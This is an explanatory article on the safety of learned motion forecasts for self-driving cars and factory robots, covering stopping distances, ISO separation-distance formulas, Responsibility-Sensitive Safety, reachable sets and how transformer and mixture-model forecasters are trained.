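# Safety of learned motion forecasts in autonomous vehicles and shared factories

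## What a robot forecasts, and what makes a forecast learned

A motion forecast is an estimate of where people, vehicles and machines will be in the next few moments. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and some robot arms continuously compute these estimates to choose their next movement. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules behind the forecasts by hand, mostly from simple physics. Newer, learned forecasts come from models fitted to recordings of how people and vehicles have moved. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this shift across driving, robotics and the study of human motion. Fitted models often have smaller average errors than hand-written rules, but they are much harder to inspect, so their safety needs separate study.

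### The cycle of sensing, forecasting, planning and moving

A robot that moves among people repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw measurements. A detector finds the objects in these measurements and labels each as a pedestrian, a vehicle or something else, and a tracker joins each object's successive positions into a path. The forecasting module extends those paths into the future, sometimes using a map. The planner then discards any route that might end in a collision and chooses the robot's next movement from the rest, as Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. The motors and brakes carry out that movement.

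In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) tested a delivery robot that uses forecasts of where people will walk to plan its path. Every 100 milliseconds, its planner searches for the speeds and turns that bring it towards its goal with little effort. At every future step, the distance between the robot's planned position and each walker's forecast position must be at least the sum of a radius around the robot and a radius around the person. The planner treats the forecast as the place where the walker will be, so if the walker turns up a metre away from it, the plan can satisfy this condition and still lead to a collision.

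Frequent updates correct many forecast errors. A poor estimate of where someone will be in six seconds does little harm if a better one replaces it a tenth of a second later and the robot still has room to react. Updates cannot make up for an error about where someone will be within the time it takes to stop, because even full braking would not stop the robot soon enough.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives 35 metres as the stopping distance for an average family car at that speed on a dry road, made up of 21 metres while the driver reacts and 14 metres of braking. The 21 metres take 1.5 seconds, which matches the average reaction time that the British research laboratory TRL drew from the academic literature, according to the road safety charity Brake's *new figures show highway code falls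 short on stopping distances*. Steady braking over the remaining 14 metres takes another two seconds. The car therefore needs about 3.5 seconds to stop on a dry road and about 4.4 seconds on a wet one, where the stopping distance is 41 metres.

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) reports that pedestrians in close encounters with automated cars moved mostly at 1.0 to 1.5 metres a second. At that speed, a person covers between 3.5 and 5 metres in 3.5 seconds, enough to get from the pavement to the middle of the car's lane. A car that brakes only once somebody is in its path brakes too late. Software reacts faster than a driver, but that shortens only the reaction time, not the braking that follows. With a reaction time of half a second, assumed here for illustration, the car still needs 21 metres and 2.5 seconds to stop,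 during which the pedestrian covers 2.5 metres or more.

Without a forecast, the car could treat people as if they were standing still, and hit those who step out. Or it could brake for everyone who might conceivably reach its lane. The region people could possibly reach, called the worst-case bound, has its own mathematical theory, but a car that always stayed out of it would hardly move on a busy street. A forecast is meant to do better than both approaches.

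A forecast's horizon, or how far ahead it reaches, has to cover at least the stopping time. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2020) notes that automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver can no longer avoid a collision, needs only 1 to 2 seconds and simple physics. Automated driving also has to handle ordinary traffic, so it needs a longer horizon. Research datasets use horizons of 4.8 to 8 seconds. Queensland's figures imply that stopping from 100 km/h on a wet road takes a little over seven seconds, so the six-second horizon common in that research would be too short for a stationary hazard in the road.

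### One walker, two forecasts

A hand-written forecast comes from rules or physics that an engineer wrote down. A learned forecast comes from a model that engineers fitted to recorded data. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) calls the first approach "sense-predict" and the second "sense-learn-predict". It also describes a third family, which infers where a person wants to go and works out a route there.

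The simplest hand-written forecast is the constant-velocity model, which assumes that a person will keep moving as they did in the last instant. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) defines the model as subtracting a walker's previous position from the latest one, then adding the difference again for every future step. Suppose the walker is two metres from the kerb, heading for it at 1.25 metres a second, and the software records a position every 0.4 seconds. The difference is half a metre. After nine steps, or 3.6 seconds, the forecast position is 4.5 metres further on, which is 2.5 metres into the road, so the planner should brake.

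Hand-written forecasts can be more complex than this. The social force model treats a person as pulled towards a goal and pushed away from obstacles and other people. The open-source driving software Autoware extends the paths of moving objects along a map, and its *map based prediction* documentation lists the horizon and speed thresholds as settings for an engineer to fill in. A person can read the rule behind any of these forecasts and say when it will be wrong.

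A learned forecast for the same walker starts from recordings. The simplest neural network that Schöller and colleagues trained takes in a walker's last eight positions (3.2 seconds) and puts out the next twelve (4.8 seconds). It has two layers of 60 and 30 units between input and output, with adjustable numbers called weights on the connections. During training, the network computes a path for a recorded walker, and the training program measures the squared distance between that path and the one the walker took. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the distance smaller. It goes through all the recorded walkers this way 35 times, after which the weights stay fixed.

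If a learned model also receives a map, and most of the recorded people who slowed down near a kerb then stopped there, it will tend to forecast that a slowing walker will stop at the kerb, even though nobody wrote a rule about kerbs into it. A constant-velocity model would forecast that the same walker will continue into the road at the reduced speed. The car would drive on under the first forecast and brake under the second, and which forecast is right depends on the particular person.

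Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, judged that constant velocity is a good approximation in most cases but misses common behaviour. Learned models improve on it by very different amounts in different tests. The usual measure is the average displacement error, the mean distance between forecast and true positions over the whole horizon. The table gives this error for pedestrians only, with one forecast per person. The recordings differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

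| Test | Horizon | Constant velocity | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schöller and colleagues, five outdoor scenes | 4.8 s | 0.39 m | 0.44 to 0.99 m |
| Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Snapshot*, city traffic | 6 s | 0.793 m | 0.567 to 0.699 m |
| Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, drives in Tartu, Estonia | 4.8 s | 1.605 m | 1.749 to 2.587 m |
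| Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026), *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, city traffic | 6 s | 0.77 to 0.80 m | 8% to 24% worse |

*Snapshot*, a model built to forecast pedestrians in traffic and trained on a benchmark of more than a million pedestrian samples, clearly beat constant velocity. It also uses a map of the surroundings, and its error at the end of the forecast horizon grew by about 20 centimetres without one. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a small network on all road users together, without a map or information about neighbouring road users. It beat constant velocity by 30% for vehicles but lost to it for pedestrians, probably because vehicles made up about nine tenths of the training data. Zabolotnii and colleagues ran four published models, already trained on other people's recordings, inside working driving software. None of the four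 beat constant velocity when limited to one forecast per person.

A mean error also understates how far off a forecast is by its end. *Snapshot* has a mean error of 0.567 metres, but its error at six seconds is 1.25 metres, and a metre is often the difference between being on the kerb and being in the lane. Despite its advantage on vehicles, Gadzhiev and Morochko's network ended more than two metres from the true position in about four cases out of five, and they say it is not ready for safe use in a planner.

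### Training data, distribution shift and the closed loop

A model's training data are the recordings engineers fit it to. Wang and colleagues point out that every dataset is finite and covers only a small part of the behaviour a robot will meet. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use.

Schöller and colleagues trained a simple network on four scenes and tested it on a fifth, repeating this so that each scene was the test once. On the scene called Hotel, the network was off by 1.59 metres on average, against 0.27 metres for a forecast that assumed constant velocity. Most people in the four training scenes walked from side to side across the picture, while most people at the hotel walked up and down it. The network had learned the direction of travel as if it were a general fact about people. When the team gave it relative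 movements instead of positions and rotated the training paths by random angles, the error fell to 0.30 metres.

Other shifts are harder to spot on a plot. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* fitted a pedestrian model to encounters with human-driven cars, then applied it to encounters with automated ones. The model's average walking speed was 2.17 metres a second, while the real pedestrians mostly stayed under 1.5. Over the 3.5 seconds of the stopping example, that error would put the forecast more than two metres ahead of the real pedestrian.

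Forecasts are hard to judge from recorded data partly because people respond to the robot. In a replay, the recorded walkers move as they originally did, whatever the software decides. Zabolotnii and colleagues tested this way, with a planner that reacted to the forecasts but recorded people who could not react to the planner. In a closed-loop test, the robot's actions change what happens next. Aslam and colleagues ran one with a real robot and one to three walkers on set routes, using a learned forecast for ten runs and a constant-velocity forecast for ten. With one walker, the learned forecast kept the robot farther away at the closest point (0.50 metres against 0.31) and got it to its goal sooner. With two and three walkers, it again kept more distance, but the robot took 26% and 14% longer, respectively. Twenty runs are few, and the walkers knew their routes, but a table of forecast errors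 could not have shown this trade-off between distance and time. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Loop* that better accuracy on replayed data does not always bring better driving.

### Roads and factories

Autonomous vehicles and factory robots run the same loop in very different settings. On a road, the people nearby are strangers of any age and state of attention, and the car has had no chance to instruct them. Speeds are high, and no fence keeps people out. Stopping is not always safe, since a car that halts without warning in fast traffic endangers those behind it.

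In a factory or warehouse, the employer decides who comes in, trains them, and can mark out where machines run. *THÖR-MAGNI Act* (2024), a set of motion recordings from staged industrial work, describes the activities there as "complex yet structured". In the recordings, people carry bins, walk in groups and interact with a mobile robot. Speeds are also lower than on the road. A mobile robot travelling at one metre a second and braking at one metre per second squared stops in one second and half a metre. Most importantly, a factory robot can usually just stop, although this means losing production.

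The forecast target also depends on the setting. A person's position on a map is too coarse for a robot arm working beside them, because the arm may strike a hand. One set of recordings used in *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tracks 15 joints on each of 20 people working next to robot arms on assembly lines, which is a small sample of bodies and habits to learn from. In a warehouse fleet, many of the moving objects are other robots, and *Physics-Informed Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Scalable Long Horizon Multi-Agent Motion Forecasting* (2025) fits its model to a month of their logged positions. Forecasts there can also use a robot's own planned speeds, whereas a car has no such information about a pedestrian.

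Hand-written rules also compete well with learned models indoors. When two people carry an object together, assuming that its present motion stays constant forecasts the straight-line part about as well as a learned model does, and *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2026) found that learning helped more in the turns.

Structure and training do not make workers entirely predictable. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and Goyal, 2026) reports a study in which 80 participants, two at a time, shared a cramped workspace with a mobile robot. Planners commonly assume that people will give way when the robot does. The participants often did not, and this worsened the robot's performance.

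### What assurance asks for

Assurance means finding grounds to trust a component before it hurts someone. Part of that is easy for a constant-velocity forecast, because it fails when a person turns, stops or speeds up within the horizon, and an engineer can calculate the error and add a margin. *Snapshot* is small for a learned model, but nobody can tell from its 140,000 fitted parameters when it will fail. Engineers have to find those circumstances by testing, and ordinary testing can miss them. Schöller and colleagues held back a tenth of their training data to check whether their networks had merely memorised it, and found no sign that they had, but the failure appeared in a scene from a different place.

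How much assurance a learned forecast needs depends on the decision that relies on it. If a car already keeps to a worst-case bound and the forecast can only make it slow down earlier, a wrong forecast mostly causes delay, though a needless hard stop on a fast road can also be dangerous. But if the car keeps its speed past a pedestrian who could reach the lane, because the model predicts that the pedestrian will stay at the kerb, a wrong forecast can kill. The same is true when a robot arm relies on a forecast to keep moving beside a worker's hand.

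## Safe distances from worst-case assumptions

A robot can also stay clear of people without forecasting what they will do. Engineers assume that a person will head straight for the robot at a set maximum speed, and keep the robot far enough away to stop before the person reaches it. Machine safety standards use this method in factories, and researchers have worked out similar rules for cars. The distances are easy to calculate and check, but they take up a lot of room.

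### The distance a robot arm must keep

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure the distance between person and robot, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short. ISO has since merged the specification into ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). Part 2 of that standard has a clause on speed and separation monitoring (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

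Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the rule as follows for a robot that brakes at a constant rate:

R ≥ v·t_r + v_h·(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

R is the radius of the protective field, the zone around the robot in which a person's presence triggers a stop. The robot moves at speed v and brakes at a rate a, and the person approaches at speed v_h. The reaction time t_r includes the delays in the scanner and controller and the time the brakes take to engage. The first term is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake. Braking takes v/a seconds, so the second term is how far the person walks before the robot stops. The third is the robot's braking distance. C is a margin for the scanner's measurement error and for how far part of a body can get into the field before the scanner detects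 it.

Take a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 2 m/s² and a person walking at 1.6 m/s.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Person's approach until the robot stops | 0.96 m | 0.56 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
| Total, to which C is added | 1.31 m | 0.67 m |

At full robot speed, the person's approach accounts for nearly three quarters of the safe distance. Halving the robot's speed almost halves the total, mainly because the robot stops sooner, which gives the person less time to approach. A controller can therefore use the measured distance to work out how fast the robot may move. The two factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied use a simpler version of this. The robot stops if someone is inside the protective field, and its speed rises linearly from zero at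 the edge of that field to normal at the edge of a larger warning field.

### Human speeds in ISO 13855

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far from a hazard to place scanners, light curtains and other safeguards. ISO replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024 but kept this speed. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for the upper limbs. The higher speed matters over short distances, where a hand can arrive well before the rest of the body. If the distance calculated with 2.0 m/s is more than half a metre, the engineer may recalculate it with 1.6 m/s, as long as the result is at least half a metre. The example robot would need 1.55 metres with the higher speed, so the lower one is allowed.

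The new edition also has a calculation for moving hazards, such as mobile robots, which adds the distance the machine covers before it stops. The example robot would cover 0.60 metres if it kept moving at 1 m/s for the whole 0.6 seconds it takes to stop. Braking reduces this by 0.25 metres, to 0.35 metres, which is the sum of the two robot rows in the table. The distance is slightly longer for a machine that might still be speeding up during the reaction time.

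ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) describes the approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard does not consider running, jumping or falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. These limits are reasonable for a workplace that trains its staff, but a pavement outside a school needs different ones because children under 14 may run there.

### Following another car

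*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its three authors worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Under RSS, a car should never cause a collision and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. The rules are based on the duty of care, the legal obligation to act with reasonable care towards people one could harm. They don't require complete safety because no car can guarantee it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, has no move that would stop all of them from hitting it, and it could rule out being in that position only by staying parked.

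Its rule for following another car sets this minimum gap:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case within the rule's limits, the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a_acc for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term, the front car's braking distance, reduces the required gap because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

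Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a_acc is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres while braking. The minimum gap is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. A gap below d counts as dangerous, and the rear car must then make its proper response, which is to brake at b_min or harder once the response time is over. A collision can only happen after the gap becomes dangerous, and when the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The rear car brakes until it has restored a safe gap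 or stopped, and the same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous again. A computer can check each neighbouring car separately and obey the strictest result, which keeps the amount of calculation small in heavy traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof for motion along the lane in KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about moving systems.

Other RSS rules cover moving sideways, oncoming traffic, right of way and poor visibility. Another requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing a different one, even if someone else is at fault. To judge whether it can, the car uses a hand-written forecast that the other vehicle will keep its present acceleration or, if it is braking, keep braking at the same rate until it stops.

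The gap depends heavily on b_max. The engineering association IEEE (2022) reports that German rules let automated vehicles assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². With that figure, the gap in the example grows to 45 metres. With no limit, it would be 65 metres, because the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

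### Which behaviour is foreseeable

The standard IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions a developer has to make about other road users. These have to include what is reasonably foreseeable, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It is technically possible for a pedestrian to leap sideways into the road at any moment, but whether a car has to allow for this depends on how often people do it.

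IEEE's overview of the standard, written just before publication, covers seven common situations, such as driving behind another road user or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each one, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. When a pedestrian is crossing, these include walking speed, how quickly the person can change direction, and how long they take to react. The standard gives the limits as symbols, so each developer has to choose the numbers. A companion review of research reports a wide range of pedestrian speeds. The average at one crosswalk was 1.5 m/s, the fastest person crossing away from a crosswalk in another study reached 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed in the table was 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter. The 50 km/h car described earlier needs 2.5 seconds to stop with a half-second reaction time. In that time, pedestrians moving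 at these speeds would cover 3.75, 11.5 and 31 metres, so a car that allowed for the highest speed would have to brake for people about 30 metres from its path.

A foreseeable limit is a judgement that some behaviour is too rare to plan for, not a physical limit. If the developer takes it from recorded traffic, it depends on where and when the recording was made, as a learned forecast does. IEEE has since published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024, on choosing and checking the values. IEEE's working group states that IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

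### Reachable sets and hidden pedestrians

A safe distance is enough when one car follows another, but a pedestrian can move in any direction. Mathematically, the worst-case bound is a reachable set, which contains every position someone could be in at a given moment while staying within stated limits on their motion.

Suppose a pedestrian is walking along the pavement at 1.25 m/s and, for illustration, cannot go faster than 2 m/s or change velocity by more than 1 m/s each second. After 2.5 seconds, they must be within 5 metres of their starting point because of the speed limit, and within 3.1 metres (half of 1 × 2.5²) of where constant velocity would have taken them because of the acceleration limit. The reachable set, which contains every position they could be in at that time, therefore lies inside both circles. The centre of the second circle is the constant-velocity forecast from the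 previous section, so the set amounts to a hand-written forecast plus the largest error the assumptions allow. A planner that uses reachable sets computes one for every person and vehicle at each future moment, and rejects any movement that would put the robot inside one of them at that moment.

If the pedestrian is two metres from the lane, the circles extend into the lane, and the car has to slow down for somebody just walking along the pavement. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) gives a worse case: if an oncoming car may do anything physically possible, no car could safely pass it on a two-lane road. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and the oncoming car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it could move three metres across in 1.2 seconds, while the gap between them closes by 34 metres.

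Koschi's method includes every movement that traffic rules allow and leaves out the rest. It assumes that pedestrians may walk across the road but not run, and that oncoming cars keep to their side. When someone breaks a rule, the software expands their forecast to cover more of what they might do next. Tests on real roads included jaywalking pedestrians and taxis that braked suddenly. Engineers use the same mathematics to forecast how a worker's arm might move. SARA shield, a safety check built on it, slows a robot arm before it could reach the worker while still moving.

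Worst-case bounds must also cover people the sensors cannot see. Koschi's software places imaginary road users, called phantom objects, wherever a hidden person or vehicle could matter, such as behind a parked van, and computes reachable sets for them as if they were real. The car has to be slow enough to stop if one of them turns out to exist. The 50 km/h car in the stopping example, which brakes at about 6.9 m/s², must have slowed to about 32 km/h if the spot where a pedestrian could step out comes into view only 10 metres ahead. In the Santa Monica crash of January 2026, a driverless car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle.

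### Conditions behind the guarantee

Papers on these methods often describe them as guaranteeing safety. The proofs are sound, but they all depend on conditions that can fail in practice.

People may move faster than the limit. If C is left out, a person running at 3 m/s towards the example robot reaches it after about a third of a second, while the robot is still moving at roughly half a metre a second. The protective field makes the collision much milder but does not prevent it. On the road, suppose the rear car keeps a 40-metre gap based on the front car braking no harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and everything else is at its limit, the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case and that the rear car cannot determine how strong the front car's brakes are.

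The robot's own brakes may also be weaker than the calculation assumes. If a slippery road limits the following car's braking to 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car needs another 18 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest separate values for wet roads, ice and snow, but the car then has to recognise the surface in time. Robot arms have a similar problem with heavy loads, because the load, the drives and the fixture all limit how hard the arm can brake.

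Most importantly, the system has to detect the person. In a factory, observer systems outside the robot do this, as Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. In the two cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a laser scanner monitors a fixed area near the floor and does not need to recognise what has entered it. A car cannot use such a simple test, because the road is full of objects that it should drive past, so it usually relies on a learned detector to pick out people. A worst-case bound does not protect a pedestrian whom the detector has missed or mistaken for a signpost. The RSS proof covers planning only, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately, with redundant sensors and a statistical argument. Replacing a learned forecast with a worst-case bound therefore removes one learned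 component but often leaves another, the detector, in place.

Even when every condition holds, the methods guarantee different things. Some mobile robots are designed only for passive safety, meaning the robot is at rest if a collision happens. That may be enough in a warehouse, since a person who walks into a stationary robot is unlikely to be badly hurt. Koschi points out that it is not enough on a road, where a car could stop so abruptly that the vehicles behind it cannot avoid a crash. RSS and Koschi's own approach guarantee that the car will not be to blame for a collision, but it could still hit a pedestrian who steps out against the rules.

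### What the caution costs

In a dense enough crowd, a mobile robot's planner can classify every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours where a person would get through. Trautman and Krause named this the freezing robot problem in 2010. Worst-case bounds on human movement can cause it with only one person present. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and takes one second to stop must allow for anyone nearby walking 1.6 metres in that time. A worker in the middle of a three-metre aisle could reach either wall, so the robot cannot pass at that speed, even if the worker is standing still to read a label. Trautman and Krause argued that more accurate forecasts of each person would not solve the problem, because people get through crowds by making room for one another, and a robot that does not account for this will still find no gap.

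Worst-case safe distances make robot arms stop too often. Many factories avoid the stops by running the robot slowly all the time. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, engineers typically set one constant speed, low enough for the most dangerous collision possible at that workplace, which lengthens every work cycle. In a German survey cited by Bajrami and colleagues, 75% of the companies that install robots said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

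Bajrami and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation tried to reduce robot stops and slowdowns in two working factory cells without weakening the safety rule. A large protective field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by keep entering it and stopping the robot. A small field causes fewer stops, but the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people walk past, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

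The team mounted a camera in each cell for several shifts and used a learned model to locate people and distinguish those working at the cell from those passing by. They then replayed the recorded movements against each permitted field size and counted the stops it would have caused. The recommended size minimized the total time lost to stops and reduced speed. In both cells, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture.

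In one of the cells, the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, or about 17%, and still meet the separation rule. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Under the distance formula, cutting 0.31 metres from the example robot's field would force it to slow from 1 m/s to about 0.77 m/s if its brakes stayed the same, so the productivity gain has to come from fewer interruptions. The study covered only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept the team from publishing the full data.

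The learned model never controlled the robot. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and the laser scanner still protected the workers, so a camera error could make the recommendation worse but not the cell less safe. The two companies would not have allowed the camera in otherwise. Even so, the team found no other companies willing to take part, partly because any change to an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment. Letting the camera adjust the field while the robot is working would require a vision system that meets the standards for safety equipment, which the team expects to be much harder.

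Parma and colleagues went further and changed the assumption about how the person moves. The standard monitor in their comparison assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s until the robot has stopped, whatever the person is actually doing. Their controller measures the position, velocity and acceleration of 18 points on the person's body. It assumes that the acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, and calculates the smallest distance between the two before the robot stops. To keep that distance above 0.25 metres, it can slow the robot or steer it slightly off its path. The controller repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

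In a 15,000-second simulation using recorded human movements, a robot arm with the standard monitor completed 41 laps of its task. With the new controller, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its target points. Because the human movements were recorded in advance, the simulation does not show how people would behave next to a much faster arm.

A plot from Parma and colleagues' test with a real robot and a live person shows moments when the robot was still moving towards the person at less than the minimum distance, although they write that their approach "mathematically guarantees safety". The controller's forecast assumes constant acceleration, which people do not keep to. In the test, the person sped up faster than the controller had estimated, and the robot could not reverse immediately. With the team's settings, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 seconds to stop. Someone who is standing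 still and suddenly moves towards it at 3 m/s² (a value assumed here) covers 0.45 metres in that time, which is more than the buffer unless the robot also backs away. A larger buffer would cover such cases but reduce speed somewhat. For future work, Parma and colleagues suggest forecasts that give probabilities for a person's next movements, so that the buffer could be smaller.

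## How learned forecasts work and what they add

A learned forecast estimates which movements inside a worst-case bound are likely. A robot can then brake early for someone about to cross and keep going past someone about to stop.

Earlier warning allows gentler braking. The 50 km/h car with a half-second reaction time must brake at 6.9 m/s² to stop within 21 metres, which is hard enough to throw passengers against their seat belts. If the car is still 40 metres away when a forecast shows that a pedestrian is going to cross, about 1.4 seconds sooner, braking at 2.9 m/s² is enough.

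### From past tracks to the next movement

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting network they built at Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly tell which algorithms run on the cars themselves, so this published network may not be one of them.

The network takes in the last five seconds of traffic as the position, heading, speed and size of every road user near the car at each moment. It also receives the road as short line segments labelled by type, and the position and state of each traffic light, with a measure of how certain that state is.

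The first half of the network, the encoder, turns each of these items into a list of numbers. It then mixes the lists through attention, the central operation of a transformer, which is the type of network behind chatbots. For each item, the encoder computes a query, a key and a value, which are again lists of numbers. It multiplies the query of item i by the key of item j, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. An exponential function turns the scores into shares that sum to one (leaving out a scaling factor):

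share of j for i = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)

The new numbers for item i are the average of all the values, weighted by these shares. Suppose a turning car's scores are 2 for a cyclist on the crossing, 1 for the traffic light and 0 for a parked van. The shares are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the cyclist's values get the most weight in the turning car's new numbers. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the queries and keys until the shares lead to good forecasts, so nobody has to write a rule that turning cars give way to cyclists.

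The second half, the decoder, forecasts eight road users together for 11 seconds, in half-second steps. At each step, it gives a probability to every entry in a fixed list of movements. Each entry is a change from the road user's previous movement, so the entry for "no change" is the constant-velocity forecast. The program randomly draws one entry per road user according to these probabilities and feeds the results into the next step. One pass through all the steps produces one possible future for all eight. Baniodeh and colleagues run 64 passes and group the results into 12 representative paths for each road user.

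During training, the program feeds in the recorded movements and looks up the probability that the network gave to each of them. The probability of a whole recorded future, given the scene S, is the product

p(future | S) = Π_t Π_m p(movement of road user m at step t | everyone's earlier movements, S)

Training maximizes this product, which is the same as minimizing the sum of −log p. A recorded movement to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. Over many recordings, the sum is smallest when the probabilities match how often people made each movement. If 30 out of 100 drivers with identical inputs turned left, the best probability for the turn is 0.3.

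Schöller and colleagues trained a small network to forecast a single path by minimizing the squared distance between the forecast and the actual path, so it could not represent several possible paths. At a fork where half the drivers go left and half go right, the single path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two, where nobody drives.

Training by likelihood has a safety weakness because rare events hardly affect the total. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 runs into the road, but a network assigns this a probability of one in a million. Averaged over all pedestrians, this hundredfold error adds less than 0.0005 to the quantity that training reduces. A tiny improvement in forecasts of ordinary walking would outweigh it.

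More data helps with rare behaviour. Baniodeh and colleagues used 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. For a given amount of training computation, the best model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and used correspondingly more data. They suspect this is partly because driving data contain few examples of uncommon manoeuvres. A small network is also easier to run on a car's computer. Researchers outside Waymo usually work with less data, since the Waymo Open Motion Dataset provides one second of past movement for predicting the next eight seconds, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

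### Several paths, each with a probability

Many networks put out whole paths in a single pass instead of drawing movements step by step. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, describe the usual form, a Gaussian mixture:

p(y) = Σ_k p_k · Π_t N(y_t | ŷ_k,t, Σ_k,t)

Here y is the path the person actually takes, ŷ_k is the k-th forecast path and p_k is its probability. N is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the forecast position for time t, and Σ_k,t sets its width. A car at a junction might have one forecast path for going straight and another for turning, each with a spread around it.

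Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence* that a recording contains only one future for each scene, so it omits a turn the driver might have made but did not. Training directly on the formula tends to make the candidate paths nearly identical, so engineers use winner-take-all training, which adjusts only the candidate closest to the recorded path.

This keeps the candidates apart but distorts their probabilities. Wu and colleagues show that winner-take-all training behaves like k-means, a method for dividing data into clusters. Each candidate settles at the average of the recorded paths nearest to it, so a common manoeuvre is split among many candidates, each with only a small part of that manoeuvre's probability.

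If 60% of drivers go straight on and 40% turn, a network with 64 candidate paths, a common number, might assign 1% to each of 60 straight paths and 10% to each of four turns. A planner can rarely consider all 64 in time, so the software usually keeps five or six. If it keeps the six most probable, it retains all four turns but only two of the straight paths. The turn then appears twenty times as likely as going straight on, although it is less likely.

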